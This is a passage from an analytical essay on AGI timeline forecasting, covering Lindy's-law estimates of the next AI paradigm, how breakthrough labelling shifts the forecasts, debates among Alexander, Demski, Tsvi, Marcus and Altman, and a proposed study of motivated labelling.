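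Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how the rule can arise. Suppose that breakthroughs come at a constant rate of $k$ a year, but nobody knows $k$, and every value from 0 up to some maximum $K$ is equally likely. For a given $k$, the chance of no breakthrough in $t$ years is $e^{-kt}$. The average over all the possible rates is

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{K}\int_0^K e^{-kt}\,dk=\frac{1-e^{-Kt}}{Kt}\approx\frac{1}{Kt}$$

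Dividing $S(a+t)$ by $S(a)$ gives $a/(a+t)$, the rule above.

In this model, the yearly chance of a breakthrough never changes. The median wait grows only because each year without a breakthrough is evidence that the chance is low. In 2026 the median wait is nine years, which puts the median arrival in 2035. If nothing has succeeded the transformer by 2033, the median wait will be sixteen years, which moves the median arrival to 2049. The nine-year figure can only be a median, because the average wait is infinite.

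Ord also shows that the effect fades if a forecaster is sure the rate is above some minimum, because very long waits become unlikely and the median eventually stops growing. The plain formula is therefore unsuitable for someone who believes that a field with this many researchers is bound to produce a big idea every decade or two.

The physicist Carlton Caves has a more general objection to the work of J. Richard Gott, who used the same formula to predict how long things would last, from Broadway plays to the human species. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that the formula is reasonable only if the forecaster can't identify a natural time scale in the process. In 1999 he collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. By Gott's rule, each dog had an even chance of reaching twice its age. Caves picked the six dogs that were over ten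 and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live to twice its age. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six had died.

We know how long dogs usually live, but nobody has similar data for paradigms, so the formula suits the transformer better than it suits an elderly dog. Forecasters do know, however, roughly how fast compute and the number of researchers are growing, and Alexander himself mentions the researchers when he answers objections.

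### Restarting the clock

The formula uses the date of the last breakthrough, which depends on which advances are labeled breakthroughs. This table shows the formula's results as of 2026, using the dates of four entries on Alexander's list.

| Last advance that counts | Years since | 25% chance within | Median wait | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
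| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| RLHF (2022) | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 56% |
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

The rows' medians differ by a factor of eight, though all the rows rest on the same facts about AI. A forecaster who counts something as a breakthrough only if it forced researchers to give up an assumption would probably date the latest one to 2017, since RLHF hardly required that. A forecaster who counts anything with a large effect has a good case for 2022. Even the sixteen-year row depends on judging the transformer a smaller step than deep learning. If it was as big, the count starts in 2017 and the sixteen years become nine.

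The shorter waits in the lower rows are for smaller advances. The two-year median is for another advance the size of chain of thought, and it bears on AGI only if an advance of that size would be enough to reach it. Someone who counts chain of thought as a breakthrough and gets a two-year median would be wrong to conclude that the successor to the transformer is due in two years.

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten noticed how much the forecast depends on the starting date. One objected that the rule is statistics with a single data point. Another applied it to Alexander's own list of landmarks. In 2007 the last landmark was forty years old, so the rule gave a median wait of forty years, but deep learning arrived in three. In 2011 the median wait would have been one year, but the transformer took six.

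A reply that appears to be Alexander's says the aim is to estimate the average time between breakthroughs, giving more weight to recent ones because conditions may have changed. An average uses more of the record than a single date does, but it still depends on what counts as a breakthrough. From 1967 to 2017 the list has gaps of 43 and 7 years, an average of 25. Including RLHF and chain of thought lowers the average from 1967 to about 14 years. If the count starts in 2010, the average is 7 years without those two and 4.7 with them. Another reader pointed out that the list omitted backpropagation, the backward error signal used to work out how each layer should change, and dated its breakthrough to about 1986. Adding it to the first list cuts the average from 25 years to about 17.

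### Strict and loose standards

A forecaster who thinks AGI needs further breakthroughs can estimate the time left by dividing the number still needed by the past rate. The standard for what counts as a breakthrough affects both numbers, so its effect may cancel out. In an invented example, two people look back over the same sixteen years. One has a strict standard and counts two past breakthroughs and one still needed, while the other has a loose standard and counts eight and four. The first expects a breakthrough every eight years and the second expects one every two years, so both forecast AGI in eight years.

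Their labels disagree about six past advances and three future ones, and their forecasts are the same. But if somebody takes the past from one and the future from the other, this happens:

| | One still needed (strict) | Four still needed (loose) |
|---|---|---|
| **Two in the past (strict)** | 8 years | 32 years |
| **Eight in the past (loose)** | 2 years | 8 years |

In general, if $p$ advances came in the last $T$ years and $n$ are still needed, the wait is

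$$\text{wait}=T\times\frac{n}{p}$$

Two standards give the same forecast exactly when $n/p$ is the same under both. In the example above, the ratio is one half under both, because loosening the standard multiplied the past and future counts by four. If the forecaster using the looser standard had thought six advances were needed, the forecast would have been twelve years. The ratio need not stay the same, because that requires the remaining advances toward AGI to have the same mix of large and small steps as the past ones.

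A loose standard is also hard to apply to the future. A forecaster can list small past advances from published papers, but most future ones have no names yet, so the forecaster tends to notice only the big gaps, such as continual learning. Counting eight breakthroughs in the past and one to go is therefore an easier mistake to make than the reverse, and it produces the two-year forecast. This doesn't show that published forecasts contain the mistake.

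Counters who agree on the average wait can still disagree about the chance of an early arrival. Suppose breakthroughs come independently and at a steady rate. The strict counter needs one event of a kind that happens every eight years on average, and the chance of that within three years is 31%. The loose counter needs four events of a kind that happens every two years on average, and the chance of all four within three years is only about 7%. Consistent labels therefore give both counters the same average, but a policymaker who asks about the next three years will get a different answer from each.

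### A model that counts insights

The Median Group built a forecasting model of this kind. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the group's definition of an insight as a fundamental advance in understanding that improves capacity without extra resources. This is close to the definition based on compute saved. According to Epoch AI's review of the model, the group listed discoveries since 1945 that it judged at least as significant as the LSTM and fitted a straight line to them. The user then guesses what fraction of the necessary insights people already have.

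The model at least applies the same threshold, the LSTM, to past and future insights, but its forecast depends largely on the user's guess at the share already found. Assuming a steady rate of discovery from 1945, 81 years ago, a user who thinks 90% of the insights have been found gets nine more years. One who thinks half have been found gets 81 years, and one who thinks a tenth have been found gets 729. Epoch AI's summary of the model gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2050 and a median later than the year 3000. Epoch AI's staff gave the model a weight of 0.03 out of 1 when they combined the forecasts.

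### What the counts assume

These calculations all assume that the rate of future advances can be estimated from past ones. There are several reasons to doubt this, and Alexander answers some of them.

Advances are not independent. RLHF chatbots and chain of thought both built on large language models, which built on the transformer. If one breakthrough makes others possible, they will come in clusters, and a forecast from the average rate will be too low just after a big one and too high during a long quiet period. The gaps on Alexander's list, 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, look like clustering, but people also remember recent advances better than old ones, which could produce the same pattern.

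Another is that researchers may find the easier ideas first. Alexander replies that fields usually gain researchers as they age, and that the two effects tend to cancel, which keeps the time between advances about constant. In an earlier essay on Slate Star Codex, he gives the example of computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year after 1971, but by the time he wrote, keeping that up took eighteen times as many researchers, an increase of about 6% a year over roughly fifty years. He notes that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and expects AI systems to join them. He therefore thinks that progress will be faster than Lindy's law predicts, and calls the law "a useful upper bound".

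The transistor figures show that more people can offset harder problems when everyone knows what to improve and how to measure it. Such work is engineering by almost any definition, so the figures are poor evidence against the pessimist's claim that extra staff do not reliably make new ideas come sooner. The reply therefore works only for someone who already rejects the pessimist's second premise. The upper bound also applies only to the median wait, and by the same rule the actual wait has an even chance of being longer than the median.

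A third doubt concerns *how many* advances are still needed. Alexander asks how big the next one must be, and his calculation assumes that one is enough. Under Ord's assumptions, the chance of getting at least $m$ advances within $t$ years works out at

$$\left(\frac{t}{a+t}\right)^m$$

If the count starts from the transformer, the median wait is nine years for one advance, 22 for two and 35 for three. The chance of one within three years is 25%, and the chance of two is about 6%. Hassabis's "one or two more" big innovations would therefore have a median wait of nine years for one and 22 for two. The next advance as big as the transformer may not be the one that AGI needs, because it might solve some other problem.

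A new idea also takes time to develop. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and if the next paradigm takes as long, the median rises from nine years for the idea to fourteen for a useful product. Alexander expects a much shorter delay. He says developers spent most of those five years scaling up, and a company that bets on a new paradigm in 2030 will already have the computers. That seems right for ideas that run well on the chips of the time, but less so for ideas that would need new chips.

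### Looking for a new paradigm only when scaling stalls

Alexander also has an argument that doesn't depend on dates. He thinks new paradigms have been useful mainly because they let scaling continue once the old method stopped turning compute into results. As long as scaling LLMs still produces results, the leading laboratories don't need a replacement and won't risk pursuing one. If scaling stalls, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories try out proposals they already have, after which progress will continue from where it stopped. If he is right, the best forecast is to extend the present trend, even if LLMs never reach AGI.

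Some companies, including Sutskever's and LeCun's, are already looking for a conceptual breakthrough, and one commenter said the start-ups of Mira Murati and David Silver are too. Another reader expected a stall to cause an economic crash and much less spending on AI. Alexander appears to have replied that demand for existing systems would keep data centres busy, though he agreed that a stall lasting several years would hurt.

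This argument is hard to reconcile with the nine-year median. The Lindy calculation counts every year since 2017 as one in which a successor could have appeared but did not. If the big laboratories have hardly been looking, those years are weak evidence of how long a search would take, and the date of the next paradigm would depend on when scaling stalls. In his earlier essay, Alexander applies Lindy's law to scaling too. Dating the scaling era from 2019, he gets a median of seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. He admits that the 2019 start date is somewhat arbitrary.

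The forecast of an interruption lasting a "few months" also depends on classifying most of the next paradigm as engineering. If somebody has already had the necessary idea, laboratories can try existing proposals, and only testing and scaling remain. If nobody has had it, they will have no suitable proposal to try.

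## Whether forecasters label advances to fit their timelines

No one can check whether somebody has already had the idea that would end a stall in scaling, so forecasters can call the advance engineering or a breakthrough, whichever fits the date they already believe in. Pessimists complain that optimists call every advance scaling, and optimists complain that pessimists describe whatever scaling has just produced as a breakthrough.

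Stated precisely, the charge has three parts:

1. Forecasters give the same advance different labels.
2. People with short timelines tend to give it one label, and people with long timelines the other.
3. The timeline produces the label, so a forecaster who came to expect a different date would relabel the advance without having learned anything new about it.

Only the third part is an accusation. The other two could be true of people who are reasoning well.

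### Bias, different criteria and honest disagreement

Forecasters' labels might match their timelines for more than one reason. One is *motivated labelling*, in which a forecaster with money, pride or years of argument invested in a date applies whichever standard supports that date, perhaps without noticing. Another is that people use different criteria, such as novelty or effect, and would disagree about how to label ChatGPT even if none of them had thought about AGI.

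The remaining explanation is *prior belief*, which affects labels legitimately whenever the label includes a guess about the future. Suppose that a reasoning model improves sharply at mathematics. Two forecasters will call the method "just scaling" if more of the same training would also work in fields where answers are hard to check. Beforehand the optimist gives this a probability of 80% and the pessimist 20%. Both think the result is twice as likely if the training will carry over as it is if it won't. Bayes's rule then tells each of them to double the odds:

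$$\text{optimist: } \frac{4}{1}\times 2=\frac{8}{1}\ (89\%)\qquad \text{pessimist: } \frac{1}{4}\times 2=\frac{1}{2}\ (33\%)$$

The two forecasters have seen the same evidence, agree on how strong it is and have made no mistake, yet they choose opposite labels. The optimist makes a mistake only if he then cites the label as a reason for his short timeline. His odds are now eight to one, but they were already four to one before he considered the model, which only doubled them.

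The calculation also gives a way to check whether forecasters are being honest. Honest forecasters who agree on how strong a piece of evidence a result is will revise their forecasts in the same direction, even if those forecasts remain far apart. They can also say in advance how much the result would change their forecasts.

### Two pivots, or none

In the 2025 dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, the AI safety researchers Abram Demski and Tsvi disagreed about reasoning models. Tsvi's test of AGI was the ability to originate ideas. He understood Demski to give about a 50% chance of runaway, self-improving general intelligence by 2029, and later put Demski's figure at 60% by 2030. Tsvi thought there was less than a 4% chance that what AI companies were doing at the time would lead to AGI by 2030.

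From these numbers one would expect Demski to call the recent advances engineering. He does the opposite. He counts two "pivots" away from "pure scaling", the chat training that produced ChatGPT in November 2022 and the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. Each, he argues, raised a ceiling. A model that only imitates text can at best do what people can write a lot of. RLHF raises the limit to what people can recognise as better, which is often more than they can produce themselves. Training on answers that a machine can grade raises it again, to whatever somebody can find a way to test. (Demski calls the pivots "architectural improvements", which overstates them if anything, since both changed the training and left the network alone.)

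Demski concluded from o1 that the leading companies were not too committed to one paradigm to innovate when a method runs into diminishing returns, and he shortened his timeline. Amodei, whose timeline is at least as short, classifies the same models as scaling. Either label can support a short timeline. If reasoning models are scaling, more scaling may be enough, and if they are a new idea, companies can evidently find new ideas when they need them.

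So the simple charge, that short timelines lead people to call advances "engineering", does not fit Demski. No observation would count against the broader charge that people choose whichever label supports their timelines, because a clever enough forecaster can make any label support theirs.

Demski seems to use "pivot" to mean an advance bigger than a tweak and much smaller than a theory of intelligence. That would reconcile the term with his statements in the same dialogue that he expects to close the remaining gaps with "more of the same" and doubts that AI needs "big, deep, once-a-century insights". This reading also fits his expectation that further shifts "of comparable size" will arrive faster as AI takes over the laborious parts of research.

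Tsvi's standard is far stricter. He means ideas that a person usually has "0 of in your life, 1 if you're lucky", and he thinks humanity has few of the ideas that a strong mind needs. By that standard, RLHF and o1 are hardly evidence about breakthroughs at all, and a company that does the wrong work three times faster gets no closer to building a strong mind. Demski asks on what basis Tsvi excludes all existing AI progress from the record. Demski says that insights come more often in some fields than in others, and that a programmer who works on a typical algorithm can often make it ten or a hundred times faster. He also expects AI to advance relatively easily because researchers can try an idea and see whether it works.

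Demski and Tsvi disagree in the same way about a single experimental result. In the BabyLM Challenge, researchers train language models on about as much language as a person learns from. Transformers reached roughly the level of GPT-2 with some design changes and more passes over the data. Demski had believed that transformers were bound to memorise many cases where people use one generalisation, and he gave up this belief because it implied that such a result was impossible. Tsvi replied, "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?" Both describe the result correctly, but Demski compared it with what his old theory predicted, while Tsvi compared it with a child.

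Demski suspects Tsvi of "god-of-the-gaps" reasoning, in which a sceptic picks whatever AI hasn't yet done and declares it fundamental. Tsvi answers that when a model does something people thought required general intelligence, they should raise their opinion of the model and also conclude that the task required less general intelligence than they thought. Demski agrees with something like this. The reasoning is sound, and chess is a fair precedent, since few people now think that playing it well takes general intelligence. But a sceptic can use this reasoning to explain away any success, unless they have said beforehand which tasks would count as evidence of general intelligence.

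### Altman's remark about a new architecture

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for many years that neural networks alone will not be enough. In March 2026 he wrote in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, had changed his position. He cited a talk in which Altman bet that there was another architecture to find, as big a gain as transformers had been over LSTMs, and advised looking for a "mega breakthrough".

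In *Sam Altman Predicts Next 'Transformer-Level' Architecture Breakthrough*, Smith quotes a longer version of the remark, in which Altman adds a second sentence saying that models are finally "smart enough to help do that kind of research". He was reportedly answering a question about which part of AI is as underestimated today as OpenAI was in 2016. He does not say in either sentence that AGI needs the new architecture, a claim Marcus added in his headline.

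The rest of the talk makes his reading harder to defend. Altman seems to have made the remark at a Stanford student hackathon on 14 February 2026. According to The Stanford Daily's *Sam Altman projects AGI development, AI integration at TreeHacks* (2026), he told the audience that anyone now in their second year would "graduate into a world with AGI in it". Those students would graduate a little over two years after the talk. A person can expect AGI from the present design and also expect a better design.

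Marcus has a point, though. He reminds readers that fourteen months earlier Altman had claimed to know how to build AGI. Altman now thinks another breakthrough like the transformer remains to be found, so he does not think the science is finished. Marcus also lists Hassabis among those who have given up on scaling, which fits what Hassabis said in January better than the even odds he gave in April.

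Altman still appears to have faith in scaling LLMs. By June, he was telling another Stanford audience that betting against it feels "quite misguided", according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back*. He granted that LLMs "seem much worse than people" on very long tasks that need good judgement.

Altman's account of the past shows how loosely an optimist can use the labels. At the hackathon he said of OpenAI's beginnings that "we had this one idea", which was that scaling deep learning seemed to matter and that they should push it as far as it would go. Partway through that story, Google introduced the transformer, which Altman uses as his yardstick for a great discovery. He treats it as part of scaling when he recounts OpenAI's history but calls it a "mega breakthrough" in his forecast. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes as research what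 most people would call scaling. R&D World reports that he called the company's latest pretraining run "two years' worth of research that is coming to fruition", while also expecting AGI within a couple of years.

Companies' spending may be better evidence of their views than the labels their executives use. In June Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left Google for OpenAI to lead its research on architectures. Less than two years earlier, Google had spent about $2.7 billion on a deal that brought him back, according to 虎嗅网's *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026). The article presents the move as part of a new consensus that the next generation of models cannot just be a bigger transformer. The appointment shows that OpenAI thinks the search for new architectures is worth hiring a very expensive researcher, but not whether it thinks AGI depends on the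 result.

### Whether tools vindicate Marcus

Marcus wants AI to be *neurosymbolic*, combining neural networks with the explicit rules and symbols of older AI. In July 2025 he argued in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* that the industry had adopted the idea without admitting it, since its newest models did better when they could write and run ordinary computer code. In April 2026 he used the title *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* to describe Claude Code, Anthropic's program for letting a language model write software. Its leaked source code included a central component of 3,167 lines, much of it one big set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better because it is neurosymbolic." In May Marcus (2026) counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in the program, and called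 its success complete vindication of everything he had said since 2001.

This looks like a clear case of relabelling. A sceptic about language models sees an impressive product built around a language model and credits its success to the part that isn't a language model. In the Hacker News discussion of the 2025 essay, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called the argument a surrender. The commenter wrote that if giving a model a Python interpreter is a win for Marcus's paradigm, then "major AI companies have been 'winning' since 2022."

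But Marcus already held this position in 2018, when he wrote in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* that the field should keep deep learning but treat it as "one tool among many". traeai's *Gary Marcus on Deep Learning* records his complaint that people ignore this, and notes that in 2022 he repeated that deep learning would need symbolic supplements. Critics can still say that he had something more ambitious in mind than a model that calls a calculator. He partly agrees, since he treats neurosymbolic AI as only the starting point of a programme that also requires knowledge, reasoning and models of the world.

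The label "neuro-symbolic" is too broad. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, describe the approach as integrating neural networks with symbolic reasoning. AlphaGo's tree search fits that description, and a chatbot that looks things up in a database roughly fits it too. A sceptic who uses the term this way can claim most future successes as neuro-symbolic, because almost any useful product will surround its neural network with ordinary software.

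Marcus's claim about *why* Claude Code is good is a different matter, because somebody could test it. Counting lines of code will not do, since half a million lines might contribute very little. One would run an older and a newer language model, each with a bare program around it and with the full one, and count the tasks completed. These figures are invented:

| | Bare program | Full program |
|---|---|---|
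| **Older model** | 20% | 30% |
| **Newer model** | 50% | 70% |

Here the full program adds 10 points to the older model's score and 20 to the newer one's. Switching from the older model to the newer one adds 30 points with the bare program and 40 with the full one. Marcus would be right that scaling isn't the reason only if the gain from switching models were close to zero or came from something other than scale. Both camps could agree to this experiment beforehand, regardless of how they would label the result.

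Other LLM sceptics have not embraced symbolic methods. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is known for the "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods using a lot of computation usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge. R&D World reports that he reversed his position on LLMs and praised Marcus for arguing that they are limited. Yet he told a reporter that adding a symbolic, hand-made element is "probably a mistake", and LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, according to Scientific American. Sutton seems to have changed his mind about LLMs while still preferring general methods. His and LeCun's views suggest that doubting LLMs is not enough to make someone see symbolic tools as the missing idea.

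### Saying beforehand what would count

Forecasters can best answer the charge that they label advances to fit their timelines by naming in advance an achievement that would change their minds. Few do, and Tsvi's attempts show why. A reader commenting on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (TsviBT, 2023) asked what a language model would have to do within three years to shorten Tsvi's timeline substantially. He replied that it would have to understand things deeply, but admitted he could describe this only roughly. He also proposed removing everything about angular momentum, a basic quantity in the physics of rotation, from a model's training text and testing whether the model could pick up the concept from a few examples.

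More than a year later, another reader said he would expect a near-future reasoning model to manage this. Tsvi answered that he would not be very surprised either, but that this wasn't really what he had meant and his example had been "very underspecified/confused". He backed away from the example openly and gave reasons, though a hostile reader could call this moving the goalposts. One reason was that historians trace detailed work on angular momentum to well before mathematicians had the notation that now makes it easy to write down, so it is unclear what one would have to remove from the text. The other was that concepts are invented gradually, over a long time, which a single test captures badly.

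Shortly before that exchange, he had given a firmer list. An AI would have to independently come up with many mathematical concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as their own, independently do insightful science, or match current language models with 300 times less training data. He predicted a problem with the last item, because someone could train a small model on a large model's internal signals, claim to have used little data, and accuse him of moving the goalposts when he objected.

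In July 2023 a commenter in that discussion inferred from Tsvi's argument that no language model would, within three years, produce a new and useful concept that a field widely adopted. Those three years have now passed. Tsvi had roughly agreed with the prediction, apart from marginal cases, though he said that he would be really alarmed only by a model that produced concepts about as well and as often as a human scientist. Since then, according to The Decoder, an OpenAI model has disproved a conjecture that mathematicians had long failed to resolve, and Altman concludes that LLMs can clearly find new knowledge. The disproof is new knowledge, but it isn't obviously a new concept that a field has adopted. Altman and Tsvi could therefore each take it as support for their own view, but because Tsvi wrote down his condition before the result, readers can see that he hasn't changed it to fit.

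Demski, on the other side, is honest about his own forecasting record. In 2016 he privately gave deep learning a 50% chance of being the right paradigm for AGI, and expected that if it was, language would come first. Although that record would flatter anyone with a short timeline, he adds that his real probability must have been much lower than 50%, because he was surprised and confused when it happened.

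### How people defend what they already believe

Psychologists have studied how people's existing views affect their judgement of evidence, though not with AI forecasters. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two invented studies to 48 students, half of them in favour of the death penalty and half against. One study concluded that the penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One design compared murder rates before and after states changed their law, and the other compared neighbouring states with different laws. The researchers switched which design came with which conclusion, so that the design could not explain the ratings. Students rated the study that agreed with them as more convincing and better done. After reading both studies, they also reported holding their original views more strongly.

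Later work supports the first of these results better than the second. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues found that people said their views had become more extreme, but measurements before and after showed little such change. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock, describes three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, in which people on both sides mostly moved a little in the direction of the evidence they read. So a forecaster's timeline probably affects how they judge the quality of an experiment like BabyLM. It is less likely that evidence for the other side makes their own view more extreme.

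Rating a study lower because it conflicts with one's beliefs isn't necessarily biased, either. Someone with good reason for a belief should be more suspicious of a single result that contradicts it, as physicists are of claims of perpetual motion. But it would be a mistake to count the belief twice, once to discount the study and again when weighing the discounted study against the belief.

Philip Tetlock's research on political experts comes closer to forecasting. Over about twenty years he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living, and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When their forecasts failed, the experts tended to say that the event had almost happened, that it would still happen and only the timing was off, or that an outside shock had changed the conditions the forecast depended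 on.

For some forecasts, Tetlock also asked the experts beforehand how likely each outcome would be if their own view was right, and how likely if a rival view was. He could then use Bayes's rule to calculate how much each expert should change their confidence in their view after the outcome, as with the doubled odds of the two imaginary forecasters above. Experts whose forecasts came true changed their confidence by much closer to the calculated amount than experts whose forecasts failed.

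Relabelling advances would give forecasters another way to defend a failed forecast. If a model does something a pessimist said scaling could not do, the pessimist can say that the model contained a new idea. If larger pretraining runs don't bring the gains an optimist predicted, the optimist can say that scaling has merely moved to reinforcement learning. Either statement may be true. Tetlock's comparison suggests checking whether forecasters are as ready to relabel an advance when the new label hurts their forecast.

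### A survey about "current approaches"

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those asked, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Sceptics often cite the figure, and it is a useful measure of mood.

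The phrase leaves "current approaches" undefined. A respondent who took it to mean larger pretraining runs could answer "very unlikely" and still agree entirely with a colleague who included reinforcement learning, tools and longer contexts and answered "likely". Reasoning models were only about six months old when the report came out, so respondents must have differed a good deal on whether they counted as current. The result also gives no date, since someone who expected a new architecture within two years could have been among the 76%.

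A revised survey could ask respondents which of a dozen listed techniques count as current, and then whether scaling those would be enough for AGI. If respondents with shorter timelines counted more of the techniques as current, part of the disagreement about AGI would be about what "current" means.

### How to test the charge

None of the arguments above rests on a study in which people with short and long timelines labelled the same advances without knowing that timelines were the point, and there may be no such study. It would not be hard to run:

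1. Researchers recruit a hundred people who expect AGI within about five years and a hundred who expect it to take more than twenty. They learn this from a general questionnaire some weeks earlier.
2. They write one-page descriptions of thirty advances, giving the problem, the earlier methods and what the new method does, with names, dates and later history left out.
3. Each person labels every advance twice, once in whatever sense he likes and once by a stated criterion, such as whether researchers had to give up an assumption.
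4. A random half of each group also reads what the advance went on to achieve.
5. A random half of each group answers a question about AGI timelines immediately before labelling.

The three explanations predict different results.

| What changes | Motivated labelling | Different criteria | Prior belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same stated criterion | The gap between the groups remains | The gap mostly closes | It closes for facts on record and remains where the criterion requires a guess |
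| The timeline question comes first | The gap widens | No change | No change |
| People learn that the advance succeeded | Each group moves towards the label that suits its forecast | People move only if effect is part of their criterion | Both groups move the same way |

A hundred people in each group would be enough to detect a large difference. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other called an advance a breakthrough, the 20-point gap would be almost three times its standard error of about 7 points. With 25 people in each group, the standard error would be about 14 points, and the same gap could easily arise by chance. Asking about thirty advances would help further, though less than running thirty separate studies, because the same people would label them all.

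The study's weak point is blinding, because any specialist would recognise a description of the transformer, even without the names, and would remember what came of it. The researchers would need many obscure advances, including some that failed, and some recent proposals that nobody has yet tested at scale. The proposals are the most valuable, because forecasts depend on work whose outcome nobody knows. The researchers could also ask the same people to label the proposals again a few years later.
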